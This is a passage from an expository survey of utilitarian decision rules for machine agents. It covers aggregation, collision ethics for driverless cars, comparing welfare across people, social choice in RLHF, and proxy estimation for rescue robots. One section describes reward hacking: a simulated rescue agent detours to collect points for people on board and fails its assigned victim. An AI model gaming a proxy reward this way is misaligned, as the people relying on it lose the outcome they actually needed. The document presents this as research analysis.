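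An agent could avoid this result by never adding claims together and always satisfying the strongest one. But it would then save one person from death rather than a thousand others from a slightly less serious harm, such as losing all their limbs. A compromise called limited aggregation adds up claims only when they are strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The adult's 24 years are about a third of the child's 74, so they would probably count, whereas a headache would be too weak to count.

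This compromise can lead to circular choices. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest claim against it, and the agent can help one of three groups:

- a child who would gain 74 years
- eight people who would gain 10 years each, or 80 in total
- forty-one people who would gain 2 years each, or 82 in total

The eight people beat the child, because 10 years is more than a tenth of 74 and their total is higher. The forty-one beat the eight, because 2 years is more than a tenth of 10 and their total is higher. But the child beats the forty-one, because 2 years is less than a tenth of 74 and their claims don't count against his. As with Campbell's three medicines, the utilitarian decision rule can't rank the options in a circle.

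Risk is also a problem for an agent that refuses to add up tiny claims. If a person's claim weakens as their risk of harm falls, it will ignore a small risk to each of millions of people, just like the agent that treats small probabilities as zero. If it instead considers the claims of those who would actually be harmed, it will find a few very strong ones.

### The Ethical Valence Theory

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure based on claims for driverless cars that can't avoid a collision. Every road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and a more serious potential injury gives a stronger claim. The car doesn't add claims together. It also gives each road user a "valence", a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it to protect that kind of person.

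The procedure works as follows:

1. The car predicts the possible collisions for each manoeuvre. It scores the harm to each road user as their change in speed on impact multiplied by a factor for how vulnerable they are. Because the car may not follow its intended path exactly, it averages these scores over what might happen.
2. It ranks the road users by valence. In an illustrative ranking by Evans and colleagues, young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young passengers, old passengers, adult pedestrians and adult passengers. When groups conflict, the one with more high-ranking members comes first.
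3. It applies a "moral profile", which says how to balance its own passengers against everyone else. Under *risk-averse altruism*, it protects the highest-ranked road user unless the danger to its passengers is severe. Under *threshold egoism*, it protects its passengers unless the danger to someone of higher rank is severe.

In the example, a driverless car carrying one young passenger and two adults can hit a young pedestrian, a wall, or an oncoming car with one young and one old passenger. The pedestrian has the highest rank and the people in the driverless car have the lowest. At 15 metres per second every collision counts as severe, but at 7.5 only hitting the oncoming car does. The last column shows what an agent would do if it gave everyone in a car that car's harm score and minimised the sum.

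| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism | Smallest total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |
| 7.5 m/s | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, the "altruistic" car runs over the pedestrian because hitting the wall would endanger its passengers too much, while the "egoistic" car hits the wall because the danger to the pedestrian is severe. At the lower speed, each car makes the opposite choice. The summing agent hits the pedestrian at both speeds because hitting the wall would harm three people. Its total impact scores are 23.3 for the pedestrian and 39.5 for the wall at the higher speed, and 10.0 and 15.1 at the lower speed. These scores measure how violent an impact is, so a utilitarian designer would still have to convert them into welfare.

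Unlike the utilitarian rule, the theory doesn't add up harms, allows partiality towards passengers and uses ranks that don't measure welfare. If a rescue agent with no passengers used the illustrative ranking in the two-victim case, it would go to the child first even if this barely improved the child's chances, because the ranking puts a person of 60 in the lowest class of pedestrians.

Evans and colleagues don't insist on this ranking, and they acknowledge that German guidelines would rule out any distinction by age. They also warn that age can enter the procedure in two ways. Old people are more likely to be badly injured, which strengthens their claims, and a society may separately want to rank them higher or lower. A designer who confuses the two could count a person's age twice.

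### Scharding's algorithm

Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, compares four policies for a driverless car that will kill someone whatever it does: kill fewer people, protect the passengers, show equal concern for everyone's survival, or recognise everyone's interests. She rejects the first because she thinks killing a group just because it is smaller disrespects the humanity of the people in it. She defends the fourth, under which the car will probably kill fewer people but doesn't choose by numbers alone.

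The philosopher Jens Timmermann's "individualist lottery" has both features. The machine picks one person at random, giving everyone the same chance, and saves that person along with anyone else it can save at the same time. If one passenger is in danger on one side and five pedestrians on the other, the pedestrians survive five times out of six, because picking any one of them saves all five.

A utilitarian car would always save the five, so one person would die. An average of 1.67 people would die with the individualist lottery, and 3 with a coin toss. Scharding objects to deciding by numbers alone, and therefore objects to the utilitarian rule even when Scharding and a utilitarian would have the car save the same people. A utilitarian can reply that the five also have their humanity, and that a car gives them too little weight if it kills them one time in six for the sake of a fair procedure.

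Leben's algorithm also does not decide by the number of people on each side, but it identifies the person with the lowest chance of survival, while the individualist lottery ignores differences in people's chances. In the two-victim case, with one person on each side, the lottery is a coin toss. It would still be a coin toss if going to the child first, rather than the adult, raised the child's chance of survival only from 0.10 to 0.11.

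## Comparing one person's welfare with another's

Unlike the individualist lottery, a utilitarian sum requires an estimate of how much each victim stands to lose, and every sum so far has measured both victims' losses on a single scale. An agent that counts years assumes that a year does as much good for the child as for the adult. An agent that counts QALYs assumes the same about a year in full health. The time trade-off can't confirm this, because each respondent compares only years within their own life.

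Deriving the numbers from people's own preferences would not by itself let a designer avoid these assumptions. Preferences yield numbers for each person, but an agent can't simply add up different people's numbers.

### The scaling problem

Economists often measure the strength of preferences from choices under risk, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. The method might assign a utility of 0 to the adult's immediate death and 1 to her survival for 24 years. If she finds 12 years for certain as good as an even chance of 24 years or immediate death, then 12 years has a utility of 0.5. Asking her enough questions of this kind gives a utility function covering all her prospects.

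The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer. As Greaves explains, if a function *u* describes someone's preferences correctly, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*.

Suppose both victims judge prospects by expected years. Years are then a correct utility function for each of them, and an agent that adds up years goes to the child first. But the designer can multiply the child's years by any positive number *k* and describe the child's preferences equally well. Going to the adult first then totals 21.6 + 7.4*k*, and going to the child first totals 4.8 + 44.4*k*, so the agent goes to the child first only if *k* is above about 0.45. When *k* is 0.4, the totals are 24.6 and 22.6, and it goes to the adult first. A quality weight of 0.4 for the child produced the same totals earlier, but here the designer has only changed the units, and the child's life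 is no worse.

Adding a constant to one person's scale doesn't change a utilitarian's choice, because it raises the total for both acts equally. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi 2008) separates comparisons of differences from comparisons of levels. A utilitarian has to know whether the child gains more than the adult, but not which of them is better off. Maximin requires comparisons of levels. Adding 3 to the adult's expected years under both acts raises the lowest figure for going to the child first from 4.8 to 7.8, above the 7.4 for going to the adult first, so a maximin agent switches to the child.

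Adler argues that a ranking should not depend on which of two equally accurate scales the analyst uses. If a theory of welfare allows no comparisons between people, every rule for combining their welfare breaks this requirement unless it is dictatorial, following one person's interests and ignoring everyone else's. Switching from a plain sum to the priority view or leximin therefore doesn't solve this problem for a designer who refuses to compare the victims.

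### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi began from the fact that economists had largely abandoned the old idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities. His aggregation theorem brought the sum back from three premises, for a fixed population:

1. The overall ranking of risky prospects, from better to worse, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
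2. Each person's own ranking, from better to worse for that person, obeys them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

It follows that the overall ranking matches a weighted sum of people's expected utilities:

V(a) = Σᵢ kᵢ Σₓ p(x | a) × uᵢ(x)

Here uᵢ is any utility function that represents person *i*'s ranking, and the weights kᵢ are positive. The first and third premises help explain why the formula is a sum. By the third premise, two prospects that are equally good for each person are equally good overall, so overall value can depend only on people's expected utilities. By the first premise, the value of a gamble between prospects must be the average of their values. A weighted sum has this property, but functions that curve, such as a sum of square roots of expected utilities,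 don't.

The theorem does not fix the weights. If each victim's death is scored 0 and survival 1, an agent that satisfies all three premises can give the child's survival twice the weight of the adult's and go to the child first, or give them equal weights and go to the adult first. Weymark, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991), therefore calls the rules that Harsanyi derived "weighted utilitarian".

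Rivals to utilitarianism each give up a premise. Adler's preferred version of the priority view, which judges final outcomes, violates the third premise because it can reject a coin toss that gives both Lillian and Maya higher expected welfare. Diamond gives up the first premise in defending lotteries. Some economists also doubt the third premise when people disagree about the facts. A policy-maker may be obliged to defer to people's tastes, but hardly to their mistaken beliefs about which option is safer.

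Amartya Sen and Weymark made a different objection, that a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities may not be a sum of welfare. Suppose the adult finds 10 years for certain as good as an even chance of 24 years or death. Her utility function then puts 10 years halfway between death and 24 years. This could be because the first 10 years contain half the welfare of all 24, or because every year is equally good for her and she dislikes risk. In the second case, her utility is a concave function of her welfare, and an agent that adds up such utilities acts like a prioritarian.

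Greaves replies that the objection assumes a scale of well-being that did not exist. Before decision theory, people could say that one life was better than another, but she argues that phrases such as "twice as much well-being" did not refer to a definite quantity. In her view, Harsanyi was entitled to give them a definite meaning by using choices under risk, and whether the result should be called "utilitarianism" is a question about words. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark grants that Broome and Mathias Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he still finds their defence of Harsanyi inadequate.

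The dispute affects how a designer should read survey answers like those Cooper and colleagues collected from participants who refused many gambles with their lives. If Greaves is right, the designer can treat the curve derived from such answers as a measure of welfare. But Greaves deliberately sets aside comparisons between people, so her defence doesn't settle what weights to give different people's welfare.

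### Robbins and his critics

The economist Lionel Robbins argued influentially in 1932 that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific basis, because each person can observe only their own feelings. A person's choices show what that person prefers, but no one's choices could reveal whose satisfaction is greater.

Harsanyi answers that everybody makes such comparisons all the time. If he can't use his ticket to a Mozart concert, he asks which of his friends would enjoy it most. He thinks people do this by estimating how someone with a particular upbringing, temperament and history would respond to a situation. He supposes that psychological laws determine utility through a single function *V*(*A*, *R*), where *A* is a person's situation and *R* is all the psychological characteristics that explain their tastes. The function is the same for everyone. Nobody knows it well,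 so people will make mistakes, especially about those whose backgrounds differ from their own, but these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless.

He also proposed a way to turn this into a choice. An impartial observer imagines having an equal chance of being each person affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. To compare the two victims' gains, the observer considers two gambles, each with an even chance of being the adult or the child. In the first, the adult survives and the child dies. In the second, the child survives and the adult dies. An observer who prefers the second gamble judges that the child gains more.

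This may only move the difficulty to the choice of V. If we multiply V by one number for people with the adult's characteristics and by another for people with the child's, the new function predicts the same behaviour from both. An observer therefore can't use the victims' choices to decide between the two functions, and two careful observers might disagree.

Harsanyi's best reply is that we have evidence besides people's choices. The adult and the child have similar nerves and brains. A burn makes both of them cry out, raises their pulse and leaves them afraid of fire. Someone who claims that the same burn hurts one of them a hundred times as much as the other needs to suggest a cause for the difference. People use the same kind of reasoning to infer that others have minds, so a sceptic who rejects it here may have to give up that inference too. Harsanyi thinks the reasoning works well for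 ordinary pleasures and misfortunes but may fail for unusual ones. For example, he admits that an outsider might never find out whether admirers of some obscure form of abstract art enjoy it intensely or deceive themselves.

Physiology is less useful for estimating how much the victims lose by dying, because a painless death produces no sensation to measure. But it can support the assumption that a good year feels much the same to both victims, which an agent can combine with the number of years each loses. Two points of comparison are enough to fix a common scale, so if being dead counts as 0 for both victims and a healthy year is equally good for both, *k* must be 1.

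In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Ng defends comparing welfare between people using a unit Francis Edgeworth proposed in the nineteenth century, the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. If every noticeable step counts as one unit, whoever feels it, an agent can add up steps across people. The weak point is the assumption that a barely noticeable step is the same size for everyone. A wine taster can detect differences between wines that most drinkers miss, but it doesn't follow that wine gives the taster more pleasure.

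Adler mentions another method, the equivalence approach, which converts each person's situation into an amount of some standard good that they would value equally. Economists usually choose income, and the time trade-off similarly uses healthy years. The approach respects people's own preferences, but the analyst still has to choose the standard good. Someone who cares little for money may rank above her neighbour in equivalent income but below him in equivalent healthy years.

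### Rescaling everyone to a common range

A designer can stipulate that everybody's scale has the same length instead of looking for evidence. The simplest version assigns 0 to each person's worst outcome and 1 to their best.

Suppose the agent counts expected remaining life but scores each victim's death as 0 and survival as 1. The designer then has to divide the adult's years by 24 and the child's by 74, which makes each victim's expected score equal to their chance of survival. This gives the same result as the survival measure, so the agent goes to the adult.

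The survival measure equates what the child gains by living with what the adult gains, so it isn't neutral, even though it involves no view about whose years are better. Harris defends this comparison, and Chappell rejects it. An agent that counts years equates a year of one life with a year of the other. A designer who chooses either measure is comparing one person's welfare with another's, and can't justify that comparison from the victims' preferences alone.

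The result also depends on which outcomes the designer uses as the ends of the scale:

| What counts as 0 and 1 for each person | Value of the child's survival relative to the adult's | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Own death and own survival | 1.0 | Adult first |
| The worse and the better of the two acts | 1.4 | Tie |
| The worst and the best act, when the agent could also help nobody | 1.5 | Child first |
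| Own death and living 100 more years | 3.1 | Child first |

A tie like the one in the second row occurs whenever two people want opposite things and there are only two acts. Each act gives one person 1 and the other 0, whatever is at stake. In Hooker's example, saving one person's life would score the same as saving another person's little finger.

The third row adds an act that leaves both victims with no chance. Nobody would choose it, but it widens the range of chances from 0.7 to 0.9 for the adult and from 0.5 to 0.6 for the child, which breaks the tie in the child's favour. Some designers would rather equalise the standard deviation of each person's numbers, so that one extreme option matters less. That makes little difference in this example. The two original acts still tie without the third act, and adding it gives a ratio of 1.47.

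One could defend rescaling as a way of giving people an equal say. That may be fair, but it is not evidence that they have equal amounts of welfare at stake.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, avoid comparing strengths of preference by combining people's choices instead of their utilities. They require society to choose A more often than B if everyone would. Under their rule, the probability that society chooses an act is a weighted average of the probabilities that individuals would choose it. If two victims have equal weight and each would choose to be helped first, the agent tosses a coin to decide whom to help first.

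The same approach supports judging a change in prices by its median effect on consumers instead of its average effect. A few rich people with a lot of money at stake can't dominate the median. But a rule that ignores how strongly people prefer things also ignores how much they lose. If a change is worth $1 each to 51 people and costs the other 49 people $1,000 each, the median effect is a gain of $1.

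### Training language models on many people's preferences

Developers of language models face the scaling problem whenever they train on feedback from people who disagree. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps:

1. People see pairs of responses to a prompt and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, so that differences in score predict people's choices.
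3. They train the language model to produce responses with high scores while staying close to its original behaviour.

The reward model gives each response one score, as if all the choices came from a single person who sometimes makes mistakes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that when people disagree, this amounts to an election whose rules nobody has openly chosen. The rules can change the result. In their example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same ballots.

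They proposed making the voting rule explicit. Developers could ask a jury to rank the responses to each prompt and combine the rankings by a stated rule before training. Or they could model each evaluator separately, predict ratings for a representative sample of the public, and combine the predictions. If the rule averages numerical ratings, people can exploit the scaling problem. Suppose two evaluators rate a response 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3. By reporting 0, the third evaluator pulls the average down from 5 to 4, closer to what he wants. A rule that used the median would give 6 in both cases.

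*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues, reports that standard reward models implicitly follow a rule close to one that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the eighteenth century. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the scores rank responses by how often each is preferred to a randomly drawn alternative. This tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over those that some people love and others hate.

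Pairwise choices also contain too little information to identify the response with the highest total welfare. The standard model of such choices, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives the probability that a person picks response *x* over response *y* as

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where *u* is that person's utility, between 0 and 1, and β measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. Let β be 5. Suppose a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from B, while the rest get 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The first group picks A 99% of the time, and the second picks B 62% of the time. Overall, each response wins about half of the comparisons, as it would if everybody were indifferent. Yet the average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.08 for B.

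Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad this can get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect. If each user makes only one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

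(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

however many users take part. This is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when it is 5, and 5 when it is 10. The proof uses a population like the one above, but with many responses similar to B. Every pair splits evenly, so a method has no way of finding A and will usually settle for something worse. Surprisingly, the guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably. A person with a slight preference then picks almost as consistently as someone with a strong one, so the choices reveal less about how much each person cares.

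A rival method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons, rather than giving responses scores. The permitted mixtures include the one that is best for welfare, so the chosen mixture can't do too badly against it.

RLHF has no such guarantee. Even without the requirement to stay close to the original model, its distortion can reach about β when β is large, twice the limit. With the requirement, it can grow exponentially. Gölz and colleagues show this with three responses, and the following figures fit their construction with β at 10:

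- One user in 5,000 gets a utility of 1 from response B and nothing from A or C.
- Everyone else gets 1 from C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B.
- Nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the original model almost never produces C, and training can't change that much.

Both A and B almost always lose to C. But a few users love B, so B beats C slightly more often than A does and gets a higher score. Training therefore moves the model from A to B, even though A's average utility is 500 times B's.

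These are worst cases, and they don't show that any deployed model performs this badly. The proofs also rely on comparisons between people. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1 and use the same β for every user. A common β means that two people who choose equally consistently have equally large differences in utility at stake, which resembles Edgeworth's assumption that everyone's smallest noticeable step is the same size. If some users choose more consistently only because they are more decisive, the model will overestimate the strength of their preferences relative to other users'.

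Developers can get more information by asking each person more questions. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish an indifferent population from an evenly split one. The time people take to answer may also indicate how strongly they feel.

Another option is to give different users different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses, each getting a utility of 1 from the preferred response and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats everybody alike averages 0.5, but a model given each user's type can achieve 1. Their method extends the guarantee of Gölz and colleagues to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's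 ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Personalisation can't help a rescue agent in the same way, because a single choice about whom to help first affects both victims.

### Other species and digital minds

Conitzer and colleagues note that small children and animals can't easily tell developers what they prefer, so other people may have to represent them. Someone representing a child can draw on memories of their own childhood, but animals' behaviour and physiology are less familiar, and estimates of their welfare vary enormously.

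Suppose the adult is in the burning house with several dogs. The agent can save either her or all the dogs, and each dog has ten good years left. One way to compare them is to count neurons. The human cerebral cortex has about 16 billion neurons by published counts, and a dog's has about half a billion. If welfare is proportional to that number, a dog's year is worth about a thirtieth of a human year. The designer could instead rescale each animal's welfare, as with people, so that its own worst experience is 0 and its best is 1. A good year for a dog then counts as much as a good year for a human.

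Supporters of neuron counts argue that a larger brain can support richer and perhaps more intense experiences. Critics reply that many neurons control movement or process vision, and that an animal with a simple mind might need strong pain to learn what to avoid. The choice of brain region also matters, because an elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but its cortex has fewer. Giving every individual the same welfare range assumes that a dog's best day is as good for it as a person's best day is for that person, which is what the designer was trying to find out.

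If a designer gives each view a probability of one half and averages the two, the result depends on the unit. If the unit is a human year, a dog's year is worth either 1/30 or 1, which averages to 0.52. If the unit is a dog's year, a human year is worth either 30 or 1, which averages to 15.5 and makes a dog's year worth only 0.06 human years. Philosophers treat this as a version of the two-envelopes problem.

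| Value of a dog's year | Dogs needed to outweigh the adult's 24 years |
|---|---|
| A thirtieth of a human year | 73 |
| The same as a human year | 3 |
| Averaged in human years | 5 |
| Averaged in dog years | 38 |

If the uncertainty is partly about how intense human experience is compared with a dog's, human years are no more fixed than dog years, even if the designer prefers human years because people know their own experiences best.

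Digital minds would be even harder to compare, assuming that a computer program could have welfare at all. Similar nerves and a shared evolutionary history support comparisons between people, and to a lesser extent between people and dogs, but a program has neither. Its behaviour is also a poor guide to how much it has at stake. Multiplying all of a reinforcement-learning agent's rewards by 1,000 does not change which behaviour earns the most reward. Developers can also adjust a language model's "temperature", which controls how randomly it picks its words. At a temperature near zero, the model makes almost the same choice every time, so anyone who measured its stake by its consistency, as the Bradley–Terry model does with a common β, would conclude that it cared enormously about everything. And if each copy of a program counted as a separate individual with its own scale from 0 to 1, whoever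 could afford to run the most copies could decide whom the agent rescued.

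## Giving a machine a welfare measure it can estimate

Even after a designer has decided how the adult's welfare compares with the child's, the agent still has to get its numbers from sensors and records, and no sensor detects welfare. In practice, the agent adds up a proxy, which is a quantity it can estimate and uses in place of welfare.

### What each measure requires

Every measure needs each person's chance of survival under each act. Most need more than that.

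| Measure | What the agent needs besides survival chances | How well it could know this in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Nothing | |
| Expected remaining life | Age and serious illness | Age roughly, from a camera image; illness only from medical records |
| QALYs | Health in each later year | Hardly at all, beyond an average for the person's age |
| WELLBYs | Satisfaction in each later year, and the neutral point | Hardly at all; the designer has to choose the neutral point |
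| Time-relative interests | Age, and the strength of connection to the future | Only by inferring connection from age, on a disputed curve |

Survival chances are uncertain too, but physics helps in estimating them. The risk of injury in a collision depends largely on speed, mass, angle and whether the person is inside a vehicle, and a driverless car can measure or estimate most of these. But Geisslinger (2024) points out in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that the car doesn't know how many people are in another vehicle or where they are sitting, so even a count of survivors involves guesswork.

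A measure that is closer to welfare leads to better choices only if the agent can estimate its additional inputs well enough. Suppose people's quality weights average 0.85 and typically differ from that by 0.1, while an agent that glances at someone through smoke typically misjudges their weight by 0.2. The agent's typical error is 0.1 if it gives everybody 0.85 and 0.2 if it uses its own guesses, so it would do better to ignore differences in quality.

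It can do slightly better still by moving each guess most of the way towards the average. The best weight to put on the guess is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.2²), or 0.2, so a guess of 0.45 becomes 0.77. The typical error then falls to about 0.09. To set this weight, the designer must know how inaccurate the guesses are.

The utilitarian decision rule already requires the agent to adjust for uncertainty in its estimates, because expected welfare is an average over all the possibilities the evidence leaves open. Using a measure that tracks welfare more closely does harm when the agent treats a poor estimate of it as fact.

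Some estimation errors don't change the agent's choice. In the two-victim case, the adult is 60, and an agent that counts years would go to her first only if she had more than about 53 years left, which would mean she was about 31. Misjudging her age by ten years wouldn't change which victim it goes to first.

### When the agent is unsure who is a child

Mistaking an adult for a child matters more. Suppose the agent can see two victims through the smoke, and one is smaller. With probability *r* the smaller victim is the child, with 74 years left, and otherwise it is a small adult with 24. Assume that the survival chances are the same either way. The smaller victim's survival is then worth

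74r + 24(1 − r) = 24 + 50r

expected years. The agent should go to the smaller victim first if this is more than 1.4 × 24, or 33.6, so *r* must be above about 0.19. It should therefore sometimes go first to someone who is probably an adult. If the smaller victim does turn out to be an adult, that choice costs 4.8 expected years, but if it is the child, it gains 20.2.

An image classifier that reports only the most likely label would hide this. If *r* is 0.4, the classifier reports an adult, the agent goes to the other victim, and the expected loss is 5.2 years.

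Errors can also affect some groups more than others. Suppose the agent wrongly puts *r* below 0.19 for 10% of the children in one group and 30% in another, perhaps because its training images included fewer children from the second group. Then 55% of children in the first group survive, compared with 45% in the second. A designer who checked only the average error in estimated age could miss this, because an error changes what the agent does only if it moves the estimate of *r* across the threshold.

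Making the probabilities accurate within each group doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one small victim in ten is a child, and the camera images are clear for one group and useless for the other. The agent can only give every small victim in the second group an *r* of 0.1. That is correct on average but below the threshold, so the agent never goes to those children first. If one in four were children, it would go first to every small victim in that group, including the adults.

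Geisslinger acknowledges that his planner for driverless cars doesn't account for worse detection of under-represented groups. He suggests that making the software more uncertain in unfamiliar situations may help. But greater uncertainty won't always make the car more careful, because a more spread-out prediction of where a pedestrian will be can lower the estimated chance of hitting someone directly in the car's path.

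An agent that uses the survival measure does not need to estimate age, so it avoids these errors. Even a designer who thinks years matter therefore has a reason to prefer the cruder measure.

### Jeremy

The early program Jeremy avoids the problem of estimation by asking its user for the estimates. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes it as an implementation of Bentham's kind of utilitarianism. The user describes each act, names the people it affects, and chooses one of five levels of pleasure or displeasure and one of three likelihoods for each person. Jeremy scores the pleasure from 2 to −2, multiplies the score by 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 for the likelihood, and adds up the results for each act. It then recommends the act with the highest total.

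Suppose a user enters the two-victim case and rates survival as "very pleasurable" for both people. With the nearest available likelihoods, going to the adult first scores 2.0 and going to the child first scores 1.4. Jeremy has no input for how long the pleasure will last, which a full version of Bentham's sum would include, so 74 years of life can get the same score as 24.

The user could try to make up for this by rating the adult's survival as only "somewhat pleasurable", which makes the child's survival worth twice as much. That is above the tipping ratio of 1.4, so the child should go first. But Jeremy gives both acts the same score, 1.2, because rounding the survival chances to three levels has raised the tipping ratio from 1.4 to 2.

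Anderson and colleagues judged the theory behind Jeremy by whether it was consistent, complete and practical, and whether it agreed with ethicists' intuitions. They thought it met the first three requirements and that a machine could follow it at least as well as a person with the same data. But most ethicists think it fails the fourth, because it could permit killing one person to save five. Anderson and colleagues therefore moved on to a program that balances several duties, including avoiding harm and respecting a patient's choices. Four training cases were enough for it to learn a rule that covered all 18 versions of one medical dilemma.

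### The Munich planner

Geisslinger developed his planner at the Technical University of Munich. It chooses a driverless car's path and estimates everything it needs by itself:

1. It generates many possible paths for the next two seconds.
2. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, and the planner calculates the chance of hitting each of them.
3. It estimates the harm of each possible collision on a scale from 0 to 1.
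4. It multiplies chance by harm to get each road user's risk. If any paths keep the risk below a set maximum, it discards the others.
5. It chooses the path with the lowest total cost, which includes the risks as well as delay and straying from the route.

The harm score is the probability of serious injury or worse, which the planner estimates from the sudden change in speed that a collision would cause:

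Δv = m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × √(v₁² + v₂² − 2v₁v₂ cos α)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the road user's mass and speed, m₂ and v₂ are the other party's, and α is the angle between them. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing 75 kg pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 metres per second and the car's by about 0.5. Separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, fitted to American crash records, convert this change into a probability.

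Geisslinger deliberately leaves age, sex and quality of life out of the score. It also treats a serious injury and a death alike. Once serious injury is almost certain, a higher speed barely changes the score, even though it makes death more likely.

The planner combines the average risk with a penalty for unequal risks and a penalty for the worst possible harm, however unlikely. Geisslinger set the weights at 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35, based on a survey of 247 people who were not a representative sample. Oddly, because the planner averages the risks, a given danger to one cyclist counts half as much relative to delay when twice as many road users are nearby.

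He compared several versions in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, many of them designed to be difficult. These are the total harm scores from the collisions that happened:

| What the planner minimised, besides delay and straying | Own car | Everyone else | Pedestrians, cyclists and similar (part of "everyone else") | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Inequality of risk | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
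| Worst possible harm | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| All three, with the survey weights | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Own risk only | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No explicit risk | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

The utilitarian version did the least total harm. The selfish version did only 4% more, but it did more than twice as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists, so the total is a poor guide to who gets hurt. The other simulated road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, which made some collisions unavoidable. The test also seems to score collisions with the same harm model that the planner uses. If so, it shows that the planner reduces estimated harm, but not how well that estimate tracks welfare.

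Estimation also took nearly all of the extra computing time. Calculating the ethical part of the cost took about 0.1% of it.

### How optimising a proxy can go wrong

An agent that maximises a proxy will seek out acts that score highly, including those that score highly only because the proxy is wrong. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, for example, a simulated rescue vehicle scores 50 points for each person on board, as a proxy for a rescue that hasn't happened yet. A detour across five safe squares to pick someone up loses 5 points for time and gains 50. The vehicle therefore makes the detour unless somebody's deadline runs out on the way, even if it will then be too late for the victim it was sent to save.

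Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested this agent and four others in 1,000 random scenarios, each with five victims and room for two in the vehicle. The utilitarian agent rescued more people than one that only followed orders, but it reached its assigned victim least often and took the longest. Two agents with extra restrictions rescued more people than the utilitarian agent. One avoided hazardous squares. The other, which they call "dutiful", also detoured only if it could still reach its assigned victim in time, and it rescued the most people.

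Part of the advantage came from avoiding hazards, because crossing a hazardous square took six units of time instead of one. When the researchers removed that delay, the dutiful agent still rescued an average of 1.54 people, compared with 1.36 for the agent that only avoided hazards. The dutiful agent was also limited to one detour per mission, so the check on the assigned victim may not explain the whole difference.

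Roff argues that many classic problems with utilitarianism reappear in AI research as reward hacking, where an agent earns reward in a way its designer didn't intend. She suggests constraints on what the agent may do as one possible remedy. The dutiful agent's check is one such constraint. It worked well in the simulation, but it would stop the agent from leaving its assigned victim to save two others. A utilitarian designer would do better to have the agent predict the outcome of the whole mission and score that.

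Even a proxy that is correct on average can mislead an agent with many options. Suppose ten victims all have a true quality weight of 0.85, and the agent's guesses are typically off by 0.2 in either direction. The highest of the ten guesses will average about 1.16, which is better than full health. With a hundred victims, it will average about 1.35. The agent will favour the victim it has overestimated most. Moving each guess towards the average reduces this effect.

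### Legal limits on using age

The designer might not be allowed to use age even if the agent can estimate it. According to Geisslinger's summary, the German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines prohibit distinctions by personal characteristics such as age. They also prohibit counting human lives against each other and sacrificing bystanders.

But the commission does allow risks to be balanced. Geisslinger explains that programming a car to minimise casualties could be justifiable if it reduces every road user's risk equally, since nobody yet knows who will be hurt. So the guidelines might sometimes permit summing survival chances.

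The European Union's August 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles are based on similar German legislation. Under these rules, the system must not weight people by personal characteristics when a risk to one human life or another is unavoidable. It must also take account of how vulnerable road users are. The rules concern road vehicles and do not settle what a rescue robot may do.

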